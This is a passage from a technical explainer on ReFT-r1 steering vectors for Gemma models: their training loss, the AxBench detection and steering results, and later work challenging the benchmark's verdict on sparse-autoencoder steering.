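The language-modelling term rewards anything that makes the response more probable, including the style of gpt-4o-mini, which wrote the positive examples. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network to generate steering vectors using AxBench's data. They also measured the responses' perplexity under Gemma, which is higher for text that is less probable under the model. The responses by gpt-4o-mini had a long tail of high perplexities, while Gemma's own responses stayed within a much smaller range. A vector trained on such data may therefore partly learn to sound like gpt-4o-mini.

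In preliminary experiments by Sun and colleagues, training on responses from gpt-4o-mini gave better steering than training on Gemma's own responses. They suspect either that Gemma's responses to the concept prompts were worse, or that the judge, which was also gpt-4o-mini, favoured text from its own model. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but if the second is right, gpt-4o-mini's style partly accounts for the higher score.

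### What each part prevents

Without ReLU, a text whose tokens all had negative coordinates along w would have a negative m, and the edit would push the text away from the concept. With ReLU, training only has to keep the coordinates of tokens without the concept from being positive, and it doesn't matter how negative they are. One drawback is that a text whose activations are all zero provides no gradient for w, so it can't contribute to training w until w changes for other reasons.

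ReFT-r1 averages only the top k activations because the labels are coarse. If a response has 100 tokens and only five mention the bridge, averaging over all 100 would shrink the signal from those five by a factor of 20. Using only the largest activation would make the push depend on one token, which might be an outlier. In the four-token example, m is 2.2 for k = 1, 1.7 for k = 2, 1.4 for k = 3 and 1.05 for k = 4.

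Choosing k also means guessing how many tokens carry the concept. If k is five and a response mentions the bridge in twenty tokens, the penalty lowers fifteen activations that should be high. If only two tokens mention the bridge, the mean includes three unrelated tokens, which are then not penalized. A small k is reasonable for landmarks and most of the narrow concepts in AxBench, but less so for a trait such as sycophancy, which can extend over an entire response.

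Without the penalty, the vector could steer well and still be a bad detector. The hidden states of a language model have a lot in common, whatever the text is about. A vector aligned with this shared part would have high activations on every token of every text. The training edit would then be large and nearly constant in size, which is fine for steering, but differences in activation due to the bridge would be small compared with differences from other causes. The penalty discourages such a vector because nearly every token would increase the loss.

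If the penalty were the only loss term, training would have no useful target, because many vectors would reach a loss of zero by never activating. A very large λ has almost the same effect, since the loss is then lowest for a vector that barely activates and barely steers the model. λ therefore balances the vector's two uses, detecting the concept and producing it.

Fixing the length of w at 1 prevents training from getting a stronger push just by making w longer, which would not make it any better at finding the concept. If w could double to (1.2, 1.6), the activations would double to 4.4, 2.4, 1.6 and 0, and their top-two mean would be 3.4. The edit multiplies this mean by the doubled vector, giving (4.08, 5.44), which is four times the original push. The penalty would only double, to 1.6λ. With the length fixed, training can strengthen the push only by turning w towards the hidden states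 that the model produces on the text. The fixed length also gives activations the same units for every concept, namely distance along a unit direction.

### How the output trains the detector

The activations become useful for detecting the concept because they control the size of the steering intervention, which affects the probability of the response. This happens even though no term in the loss compares an activation with a label.

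Let g be the direction in which a small extra shift of the text's hidden states would reduce the language-modelling loss fastest, and let h̄ be the average hidden state of the top k tokens. If their activations are all positive, then m = h̄·w, and gradient descent on the language-modelling term changes w in proportion to

mg + (g·w)h̄.

The first part, mg, trains steering in the ordinary way, by turning w towards the shift that would most help the model predict the response. The second part, (g·w)h̄, trains detection. If a stronger push along w would help, g·w is positive and w turns towards the hidden states of the tokens that already score highest, so those tokens score higher and get a larger push next time. If a stronger push would hurt, g·w is negative and w turns away from those hidden states.

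For example, with g = (0, 1) and the four tokens above, g·w = 0.8 and the top two tokens have the average hidden state h̄ = (1.5, 1). The steering part is 1.7 × (0, 1) = (0, 1.7) and the detection part is 0.8 × (1.5, 1) = (1.2, 0.8), so the two uses of the vector contribute about equally to this step. Their sum is (1.2, 2.5). Most of it lies along w, and the length constraint cancels that part. The rest turns w slightly towards the vertical.

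The penalty contributes −λ times the sum of the hidden states of all other tokens with positive activations. In the example, that sum is just the third token's state, (0, 1). Together, the detection part and the penalty produce something like DiffMean within a single text, adding the hidden states of some tokens and subtracting those of others. What the two groups share cancels at least in part, leaving what distinguishes the high-scoring tokens. Unlike DiffMean, which takes its groups from the labels, ReFT-r1 chooses them with the current vector. This choice is arbitrary at first and improves only as the vector does, so a bad start could in principle reinforce the wrong tokens.

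### Where the negative examples come in

According to Sun and colleagues, AxBench uses negative examples to train and evaluate concept detection, and the ReFT-r1 vectors were also trained on them through the joint loss. As written, that loss treats all examples alike and doesn't use their labels, so any difference between positive and negative examples has to come from the responses.

A negative response is one that the Gemma model wrote without any concept. If Gemma sampled it directly from its own probabilities, any edit that changes the model's predictions lowers the response's log probability on average, so the loss is lowest when the push is zero. On positive responses, a push towards the bridge lowers the loss. A single vector can work well on both kinds of response only if m is large on the positive ones and close to zero on the negative ones, as a detector's output should be.

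This pressure is uneven, though. The unedited model is already at the optimum for its own responses, so a small push raises the loss very little, and the increase grows roughly with the square of the push. Training will therefore suppress large activations on negative texts much more strongly than small ones. The penalty reduces some of the small ones, but not those in the top k. Training also suppresses activations only on the kinds of text in the negative set, which doesn't include the hard negatives.

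Negatives seem to matter much less for steering. Sun and colleagues dropped them for all versions of their network. The simplest version produces one fixed vector for each concept, as ReFT-r1 does. On Gemma-2-2B, its steering score was 0.512 for concepts in its training set, compared with 0.509 for ReFT-r1. The two methods differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives, but it shows that a method can steer as well as ReFT-r1 without them.

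### Using the vector after training

To detect the concept, ReFT-r1 computes h·w for each token and takes the largest value as the text's score. This needs only one dot product per token beyond running the model up to the chosen layer. The per-token values also show which tokens produced the score.

To steer, one adds the same multiple of w to every token:

hᵢ + aw.

Here a is the steering factor, chosen by the user, multiplied by the concept's largest activation on the evaluation data. With a steering factor of 1.5 and a largest activation of 2.2, a is 3.3, and the edit adds (1.98, 2.64) to each hidden state. The push in the training example was 1.7, so this one is about twice as strong. Multiplying by the largest activation puts concepts on a common scale, so a factor of 1 always gives a push equal to the concept's largest activation, whether that is 2 or 60.

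The rule for the size of the push therefore changes between training and use, and this is hard to avoid. In training, the whole response is there from the start, so its activations can set the push even for the first token. When the model generates a response, the later tokens don't exist yet. A prompt about private schools doesn't mention the bridge, so the activations for that concept would be near zero, and the training rule would barely push the model to mention the bridge unless the bridge had already come up.

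The appendix to *HYPERSTEER* gives a test-time formula for ReFT-r1 that is probably the training edit, carried over by mistake. The formula multiplies w by the mean of the top k activations, as in training, but the sentence that introduces it refers to activations on the evaluation set and a strength for each concept. Another part of the appendix says that ReFT-r1 needs an extra step to compute the maximal activation of every concept. This matches the rule in *AxBench*, which uses a fixed strength per concept. The instructions for the AxBench code also fit this rule, since Wu and colleagues give separate commands for computing activations and for steering.

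Taking a maximum makes the scale sensitive to a single odd token. If one token in the evaluation data had an activation of 5 instead of 2.2, a steering factor of 1.5 would give a steering strength of 7.5 instead of 3.3. AxBench can correct for this because it tries several factors, selects the best one on one set of responses, and reports the score on another. Someone who uses a default factor doesn't get this correction.

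### The probe and the supervised steering vector

ReFT-r1 combines two older methods. From the linear probe it takes the use of a dot product as a score for each token. From the supervised steering vector (SSV) it takes the language-modelling objective. SSV is the AxBench version of the method that Subramani and colleagues introduced in 2022. It applies the edit

hᵢ + w

to every token and chooses w to minimise

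−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎; edited)

over the positive examples. The push is the same for every text, so training on negative examples as well would only force a compromise between texts that need the push and texts that it harms. ReFT-r1 can use both because its push depends on the text.

SSV's main weakness as a detector is that its objective doesn't include h·w. The vector is trained to produce the right output when added, and it can do so even if no hidden state on real text has a large coordinate along it. For instance, the vector that made LLaMA-7B recite *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* need not have a high dot product with the hidden states of a text about Alice. An SSV may still work as a detector, but any success comes from how the model happens to be organised.

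A probe, by contrast, is trained without editing the model's activations, so it can learn a direction that later layers don't use. In practice, probes steer very badly. Their average steering score on Wu and colleagues' leaderboard is 0.098, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1.

Mislabelled words such as "the" also harm the probe more than ReFT-r1, because the probe's loss compares every token with the label of the whole text. Some of the probe's mistakes are therefore about where in the text the concept is. ReFT-r1's top-k rule reduces these mistakes without additional labels, because it requires only a few high activations in each positive text.

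Using one vector for both tasks is a disadvantage if the best direction for detection differs from the best direction for steering, because w then has to be a compromise between them. If the two directions were perpendicular, a vector halfway between them would be at 45 degrees to each, with only 71% of its length along either one. An SAE avoids this constraint by having separate encoder and decoder vectors. The advantage of ReFT-r1's single vector is that a person who inspects the tokens with high activations is looking at the same direction that steers the model. If the two best directions were far apart in most cases, ReFT-r1 should do badly at one task or the other. Wu and colleagues found it competitive at both, which suggests that the compromise is usually small for the concepts in AxBench.

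### A dictionary of 16,000 concepts

Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 vectors for about 16,000 concepts and released them as dictionaries for the two Gemma models, along with matching dictionaries for DiffMean. Each entry pairs a vector with a description of its concept. The ReFT-r1 dictionary for Gemma-2-9B contains about 57 million numbers.

Sun and colleagues estimate that training a single ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion arithmetic operations. The A100 graphics processor they used can perform at most 312 trillion per second, so training all 16,000 vectors would take about nine and a half hours at full speed. Real training runs well below full speed, and the larger model needs more computation. Even so, a university group could manage the computation for such a dictionary.

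The model card for the larger model's dictionary, *gemma reft r1 9b it res*, describes it as a "drop-in replacement for SAEs", which is true for finding a named concept in a text or steering towards it. An SAE also rewrites each hidden state as a sum of its entries. The ReFT-r1 dictionary can't do this because its training treats every concept separately. If two entries had nearly the same meaning and each had an activation of 2 on some token, adding their contributions would count the same part of the hidden state twice. An SAE learns its entries together, and its training penalizes that error. The ReFT-r1 dictionary also doesn't measure how much of a hidden state its concepts leave unexplained.

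ReFT-r1 learned a new vector for each description taken from the SAE entries. In an SAE, the direction is learned first and the description added later may not fit it, whereas ReFT-r1 starts with the description and learns a direction for it. Sun and colleagues point out, about the same data, that the concepts can't be of higher quality than the original labels.

Some of those labels are vague. On Neuronpedia (2025), a website for browsing such dictionaries, one entry at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B is labeled "terms related to user experiences and interface elements", which is broad but usable. Another is labeled "references to specific entities and their relationships within a context", which fits almost any newspaper paragraph. When gpt-4o-mini writes 72 responses for a label like this, they may share little that sets them apart from ordinary responses, except gpt-4o-mini's writing habits. The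 entry still gets a vector and a strength, but it's hard to say what the vector should detect.

Neuronpedia lists a steering strength of 72.5 for the interface entry and 59.25 for the one about entities. The two vectors have the same length, so the suggested interventions differ in size by about a fifth, which shows why strength has to be set separately for each concept. The site also runs the dictionary on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about three million tokens of text that wasn't written for this purpose. Users can compare where an entry activates with its label. This helps check the training data, because a vector that had mainly learned the style of gpt-4o-mini should activate on text unrelated to its label.

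Vectors for related concepts tend to cluster. The vector for one programming language, for example, is closer to the vectors for other programming languages than to one for bridges. The loss never involves two concepts at once, so this similarity must come from the model's hidden states or from the training texts. Sun and colleagues also trained a network to predict a ReFT-r1 vector from its description alone. The vectors it predicted for new descriptions still steered the model, though less well, so ReFT-r1 vectors must be systematically related to what their descriptions mean.

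However, the training texts could account for some of the clustering, since the vectors for programming concepts probably share a component for code in general. Suppose two vectors are each an equal mixture of this shared component and a component for their own concept, with all three components perpendicular. The cosine similarity of the two vectors (their dot product, since both have length 1) would be 0.5, even though the concepts themselves have nothing in common. Clusters within a genre, such as legal terms separating from medical ones, are better evidence that the vectors reflect how the model organises concepts. Both kinds of text come from the same pool of instructions, so the shared genre can't explain the separation.

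## How ReFT-r1 compares with prompting, finetuning and sparse autoencoders

ReFT-r1 trains one vector for two tasks, and AxBench tests the tasks separately at four sites, each of which is one layer of one model. The sites are layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Both models are the instruction-tuned versions, which Google trained further to answer requests. Each site has its own list of 500 concepts.

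### How AxBench scores a method

For detection, each method scores about 72 texts per concept, including hard negatives, which use related words in another sense. AxBench computes the AUROC for each concept and averages it over all 500 concepts.

For steering, AxBench draws ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of open-ended requests for testing chat models. The steered model answers each instruction at 14 steering factors, in at most 128 tokens. That makes 140 responses per concept, and 70,000 across all concepts for each steering method at each site. AxBench picks the factor that scores highest on five of the instructions and reports the score on the other five.

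The judge is gpt-4o-mini. It gives every response three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, answering the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or 0 if any mark is 0. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Marks of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33.

Under AxBench's marking scheme, a response can score well by adding the concept to an adequate answer, but not by replacing the answer with the concept. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of each, from Gemma-2-9B steered with SAE entries. With an "alcohol" entry turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5.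 With a "China" entry turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a tour of Beijing. It got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

A response is scored 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, and it scores 0 overall if it gets a zero for the concept, the instruction or fluency. Every other score is at least 1, so the share of responses scoring above zero can't exceed a method's average score. ReFT-r1 averages 0.543, so at least 45.7% of its responses got a zero for at least one of the three.

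### Detection

Four methods did almost equally well at detection. Averaged over the four sites, DiffMean had an AUROC of 0.942, the linear probe 0.940, ReFT-r1 0.938 and prompting 0.929. Prompting here means asking a language model whether the concept is present in the text. SAEs scored much lower, at 0.695.

ReFT-r1 placed third because of one site, layer 31 of the larger model, where it scored 0.869 against 0.921 for DiffMean and 0.942 for the probe. It beat both at the other three sites, with 0.952, 0.965 and 0.966. Wu and colleagues conclude in their conference summary of AxBench that simple statistical checks inside the model beat everything else at detection. DiffMean's lead over ReFT-r1 is tiny, but someone who only wants a detector has little reason to choose ReFT-r1, because DiffMean needs only two averages and no training and so takes much less compute.

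The methods that find their direction without labels did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.712 for LAT and 0.652 for PCA, as expected if the concept is rarely the largest source of variation among the hidden states. More surprisingly, the supervised steering vector (SSV) had an AUROC of 0.912, even though its loss contains no detection term. Training a vector to produce a concept can evidently give a fairly good detector by itself, at least for AxBench's mostly narrow concepts.

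### Steering

The steering scores are much further apart.

| Site | Prompting | LoReFT | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | DiffMean | SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
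| Mean | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

To test prompting, AxBench has a language model write a short instruction to include the concept in every response, then puts that instruction before the user's request. LoReFT did as well as prompting on the smaller model. Prompting leads overall because its score was 50% higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while LoReFT's hardly changed. The larger model is presumably better at following an instruction to mention something, an ability that steering vectors don't use, at least not directly.

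Wu and colleagues also describe full finetuning as "close behind" prompting in their conference summary. That is fair for the smaller model, where full finetuning averaged 0.676 and prompting averaged 0.715. AxBench has no full-finetuning score for the larger model, on which LoRA scored little more than half as much as prompting.

ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as DiffMean and was the only rank-1 method that came close to LoRA. ReFT-r1 and LoRA were practically tied at layer 10 of the smaller model. Wu and colleagues call ReFT-r1 "competitive on both tasks" in the published abstract, but how competitive it is at steering depends heavily on the model and layer. It reached 91% of prompting's score at layer 10 of the smaller model and 37% at layer 31 of the larger one.

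ReFT-r1, DiffMean and SAEs all did worse at the later layer of each model. ReFT-r1's score fell by 0.124 on the smaller model and 0.229 on the larger one. The different concept lists used for the two layers are unlikely to be the reason, because prompting doesn't depend on the layer and its scores changed by at most 0.033 between the two lists for each model.

ReFT-r1's training may have worked less well at layer 31, as its weak detection result there suggests. Another possible reason is that an edit at a late layer leaves the model less computation in which to fit the concept into the sentence, but ReFT-r1 scored higher at layer 20 of the smaller model, with only five layers remaining, than at layer 31 of the larger one, with ten remaining.

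AxBench also reports win rates against SAEs. For each concept, a method wins if it has a higher steering score than the SAE, and a tie counts as half a win. ReFT-r1's win rate is 81.8% in the results table but 88.0% in the text. The first figure is safer because it matches the average of the table's rates for the four sites. DiffMean's win rate is only 58.7%, partly because concepts on which both it and the SAE score zero count as ties.

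### Testing the test

Each concept's average covers only five scored instructions, so if one response's score changes from 0 to 1.5, the average moves by 0.3. The average over 500 concepts is much steadier. Scores lie between 0 and 2, so the standard deviation across concepts can't exceed 1, and the standard error of a site's average is at most 1/√500, or about 0.045. At every site, the gap between ReFT-r1 and DiffMean is too large to be sampling noise, but the 0.004 gap between ReFT-r1 and LoRA at layer 10 could easily be noise.

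The steering factor is chosen from 14 options using only five instructions, so a factor will sometimes score best by chance, and a badly chosen factor lowers the score on the other five instructions. Prompting has no factor to choose, so this doesn't affect its score. The steering scores are therefore probably a little lower than the same vectors would get with better-chosen factors.

The judge, gpt-4o-mini, is a bigger worry. Jørgensen and Hansen collected responses that it scored 0 for the concept even though the concept, or something close to it, was present. With an "ornithology" entry amplified, the model described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. With a "cavalry" entry, it brought a horse into a sentence about a chicken. With a "spain" entry, it wrote a code comment in Spanish. A single zero makes the whole score zero, so these mistakes have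 a large effect. They probably hurt steering vectors more than prompting, since a model given an explicit instruction tends to name the concept.

In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, Danish bachelor students tended to give some marks more generously than the judge, gpt-4o-mini, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

The judge also wrote the positive training examples. Sun and colleagues suspected that this could raise the scores of methods that learn its style, which would help ReFT-r1, LoReFT and LoRA but not prompting. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, where they kept gpt-4o-mini as the judge but used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the training data. They ran 23 methods on AxBench's concepts at layer 20 of both models. The two texts in each training pair answered the same instruction,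 and each method used one steering factor for all concepts. The table shows the change in average scores from the unsteered model for 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | Gain in concept mark | Loss in instruction mark | Loss in fluency mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 |
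| SSV | 0.706 | 0.541 | 0.348 |
| DiffMean | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

ReFT-r1 still produced the concept much more often than DiffMean, and with less damage to fluency, so its advantage doesn't depend on having learned the judge's style. Prompting still did better than ReFT-r1 on all three scores. LoReFT and LoRA expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but answered the instructions less well. When Yang and colleagues added measures of knowledge, reasoning and safety, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects.

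Although DiffMean's full effect is small, it has one practical advantage. It kept a relatively large share of that effect when Yang and colleagues trained it on only a few examples, while ReFT-r1 needed more data to approach its full performance.

SSV's average steering score in *AxBench* was 0.026, the lowest of all the methods, but in the rerun it produced the concept about as strongly as ReFT-r1. The most likely explanation is the training settings. Wu and colleagues chose these by how well each method detected concepts, and a setting that makes SSV a good detector may make it useless for steering. This was less of a risk for ReFT-r1, because its loss trains detection and steering together. Joint training still seems to help, since ReFT-r1 lost less than SSV on instructions and fluency for about the same gain. But its benefit over SSV, its closest relative, is far smaller than it appeared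 in *AxBench*.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

SAEs did worse than DiffMean, a simple baseline, at both tasks in *AxBench*. This result was unwelcome because much of the hope for SAEs rested on using their entries to control models. Several later papers have challenged the finding.

AxBench takes its concepts from the automatic descriptions of SAE entries. This helps SAEs because every concept is sure to have an entry. But the descriptions can be wrong, and these errors hurt only SAEs. If an entry for legal contracts is described as "business agreements", ReFT-r1 trains a new vector for business agreements, while the SAE has to steer toward business agreements with a vector for legal contracts.

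When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the SAE entry that best distinguished positive from negative texts, the average AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Poor descriptions therefore account for most of the SAEs' weakness at detection. The average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so finding an entry that responds to the concept didn't help the model to produce it.

Two other features of the test look unfair to SAEs but probably had little effect on their scores. First, the SAEs for the smaller model came from its base version, but AxBench applied them to the instruction-tuned version. If this mismatch were important, SAEs should have scored lower on the smaller model than on the larger one, but they averaged 0.164 on the smaller and 0.166 on the larger. Second, AxBench steered by adding the entry's decoder vector, but clamping the entry's activation instead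 scored only about half as much.

### Choosing entries by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong entries. They distinguish entries that respond to particular words in the input from entries that make the model write particular words. For example, an entry at layer 8 of one Gemma-2 model responded strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up a little did nothing useful, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". An entry at layer 22 made the model write fluently about hair.

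To tell the two kinds apart, they compute an output score for each entry:

1. They multiply the entry's decoder vector by the matrix that turns final hidden states into word predictions. This technique, the logit lens, gives the 20 tokens that the vector would favour most if it acted directly on the output.
2. They run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the entry turned up strongly.
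3. They take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and multiply its probability by a factor that is close to 1 for a top-ranked token and close to 0 for a bottom-ranked one.
4. They subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model. Because the opening is neutral, this is close to zero, and one run of the model per entry is enough.

The score requires no labelled texts. In random samples from every layer, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the entries, and the rest were clearly better at steering. Few entries scored high both for responding to a set of words and for producing them. This could explain why steering didn't improve when Wu and colleagues chose entries by AUROC, since they may simply have selected better detectors.

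Arad and colleagues then applied the filter to AxBench's concepts on Gemma-2-9B. The table sets their results beside those in *AxBench*.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
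| ReFT-r1 in *AxBench* | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA in *AxBench* | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but much of it comes from the rerun. At layer 31, the rerun raised the score by 0.247 before any filtering, and the strictest filter added only 0.083. At layer 20, the rerun added 0.102 and the strictest filter added 0.253. They suggest that the rerun scored higher because they had to draw new instructions, or because the judge is unstable. Neither explanation is very convincing, since the layer 31 score nearly tripled and the averages cover hundreds of concepts. The order of the layers also changed, with layer 20 scoring higher in *AxBench* and layer 31 scoring higher in the rerun.

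They may have combined the marks differently, which could have contributed. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages. Arad and colleagues write that they computed the harmonic mean "for each feature" (that is, each entry), so they may have averaged the marks first. Suppose that one response gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method gives both responses 0, so the final score is 0. Averaging first gives marks of 1, 1 and 2, and a final score of 1.2. If Arad and colleagues averaged first, their scores aren't comparable with AxBench's.

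The filter also makes the scores harder to compare, because the filtered averages cover only the entries that passed, while ReFT-r1's average covers all 500 concepts at the site. The concepts that passed may be easier for every method, including ReFT-r1, because an entry that promotes a clear set of words probably has a description that a judge can recognise. The increase from 0.338 to 0.546 at layer 20 could therefore partly reflect a small and unusual set of concepts.

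They also overstate how close filtered SAEs come to the best method at layer 20. They say that filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of its score, but the SAEs' 0.546 is 90.7% of LoRA's 0.602. The SAEs' score is 87% of ReFT-r1's and 70% of LoReFT's.

Still, the filter's effect relative to the unfiltered rerun is evidence that entries differ a great deal in how well they steer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) supports this. It discarded entries with almost no effect, then tested how strongly each remaining entry had to be turned up before the output responded. At layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the tested entries produced no response at any strength in the tested range, compared with 46% at layer 36. A user who picks a late-layer entry by its description therefore has a good chance of getting one that barely works.

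*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives another reason why a single entry may steer poorly. Large dictionaries often split a concept into several narrower entries. Across several steering methods and tasks, picking only the entries most strongly statistically associated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer. Entries whose vectors resembled a linear probe's direction steered about equally well, even if their association was weaker. If a concept is split this way, AxBench's rule of using one entry per concept limits what SAEs can achieve.

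### Relabelling the entries

Jørgensen and Hansen instead replace the descriptions. They say in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but make the narrower claim in their abstract that SAEs perform nearly as well as LoRA. SAEs still fall short of prompting.

Their labels are the tags that users gave to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. For each post, they compute the share of tokens on which an SAE entry is active. They predict that the post has the tag if this share is above a threshold, which they choose so that the predictions best match the actual tags.

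The method measures how well an entry fits a tag with a version of the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted posts that have the tag) and recall (the share of posts with the tag that the entry finds). Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, so the method calculates it as if every tag appeared on one post in a thousand. For a tag that appears on one post in a hundred, this makes each false alarm count about ten times as much, which favours entries that rarely activate on other subjects. The method drops tags with fewer than 50 posts and entries with an output score below 0.001, and keeps the 50 best matches.

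They also choose the steering strength more carefully than AxBench does. They clamp the entry's activation to one of 20 values between 100 and 575 and generate responses to 20 instructions at each value. They then pick the best strength on 15 instructions, score it on the other five, and average the scores over many such rounds. AxBench multiplies its factor by each entry's largest activation, so its strengths also differ between entries, contrary to their description of AxBench as using one value for all. But AxBench had only five instructions for choosing the factor.

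Jørgensen and Hansen give their results only in graphs. At layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, the matched entries scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several of the forums. That baseline scored 0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31, so the matched entries would be roughly level with ReFT-r1 at the earlier layer and ahead of it at the later one. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random entries with their original descriptions, and these scored largely in line with AxBench's low results. This makes it seem more likely that Arad and colleagues' high unfiltered scores were particular to their setup.

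Even with the original descriptions, the entries that Jørgensen and Hansen's method selected steered better than random ones, so some of the improvement must come from the entries themselves. The editing method can't explain the high scores, because they used clamping, which had done worse in *AxBench*. Sparsity doesn't explain much either. Their main SAEs activate only about ten entries per token, far fewer than AxBench's, but less sparse SAEs worked nearly as well in their tests.

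In the two challenges to AxBench, Arad and colleagues consider the output score essential, while Jørgensen and Hansen found that leaving it out made little difference. These findings are compatible, because Jørgensen and Hansen used a threshold of 0.001, and at that threshold Arad and colleagues' gains were also modest, at 0.080 and 0.028. The large gain appeared only at a threshold of 0.1, and only at layer 20.

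Arad and colleagues say that an entry's activations predict very little about how well it will steer, but Jørgensen and Hansen relied mainly on activations to find entries that steer well. They may disagree partly because they looked at different patterns. Arad and colleagues checked whether the tokens that most activate an entry are the same ones that its vector promotes, which picks out entries that detect single words. An entry that is active on a large share of a post about baseball is more likely to represent the subject rather than a single word.

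The comparison with LoRA is uneven, however. AxBench trained and scored LoRA on 500 descriptions of SAE entries, many of them vague or narrow. Jørgensen and Hansen scored SAEs on short, popular, easily judged tags such as "dinosaur", "alcohol" and "china", and kept only tags that some entry matched well. They didn't train LoRA or ReFT-r1 on the same tags. Prompting also scored clearly higher on the tags than on the original descriptions, as one would expect if the tags are easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between SAEs and prompting in the concept mark nearly closed, which easier labels alone wouldn't cause. This is good evidence that the chosen entries represent the concepts their tags name, but it doesn't show how LoRA would have scored on those tags.

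The selection also removes the original appeal of SAEs, because it requires thousands of labelled posts. It worked at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had kept out of all their tuning, so they didn't just fit it to one layer. But they couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for that model.

The evidence still supports the claim that some entries in SAE dictionaries steer about as well as a trained vector, and that AxBench often missed them when choosing entries. A fair comparison would train ReFT-r1 and LoRA for the tags that Jørgensen and Hansen selected, at the same layers and with the same procedure for choosing strengths. Yang and colleagues tested SAEs and ReFT-r1 on the same concepts and layer, but they used AxBench's two ways of choosing entries. On Gemma-2-2B, both kinds of SAE steering improved the steering score by less than 0.1.

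Even if sparse autoencoders did well in a comparison on equal terms, a practical difference would remain. If a filter flags the autoencoder's entry for a concept as likely to fail, the user has to find another entry or give up on the concept. With ReFT-r1, the user can train a vector for any concept that a language model can write about, though how well the vector steers depends on the training objective.

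## Training methods that followed ReFT-r1

ReFT-r1 trains its vector to make example responses more probable and to have low activations on tokens that don't carry the concept. Most later methods kept only the first goal and used different training to reach it. Some researchers trained vectors at many steering strengths at once, some used pairs of steered and ordinary responses, and some trained vectors to reproduce a prompt's effect on the hidden states. Others trained a network to produce a vector from a concept's description, so a new concept needs no separate training.

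### Sampling the steering factor during training

The supervised steering vector (SSV) in *AxBench* learns to work when the edit adds it exactly once, but the benchmark then tests it at 14 strengths. Wu, Yu and colleagues removed this mismatch. They kept the language-modelling objective and the simple edit

h + αw,

but drew the steering factor α at random during training, from the values 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20. At test time they tried the same ten values plus 25, 30, 40 and 50. The loss contains no detection term and uses no negative examples. The edit also includes one learned number that shifts every entry of the hidden state equally, so it isn't strictly rank-1, but the idea is the same.

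Sampling the factor α during training means that w has to be a direction that helps at both weak and strong steering. It also affects how fast the vector can learn. If g is the gradient of the loss at the hidden state, the gradient for w is αg, and with α = 10 a change of 0.1 in w moves the hidden state by 1. This matters because hidden states grow longer with depth, and a push much shorter than the hidden state does very little. The trained vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30, and Wu, Yu and colleagues chose the factors so that factor times length would roughly match the usual length of a hidden state at that layer. When they trained without sampled factors, the steering score varied much more across combinations of training settings.

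The user still has to pick a factor at the end (some later methods instead learn the factor together with the direction).

A plain vector trained this way scores 0.663 and 0.568 at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and 0.788 and 0.580 at layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. It beats ReFT-r1 at all four sites, by only 0.030 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B but by 0.158 and 0.179 at the two Gemma-2-9B layers. SSV, which has nearly the same formula and objective, had scored no higher than 0.072.

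### Whether steering needs detection

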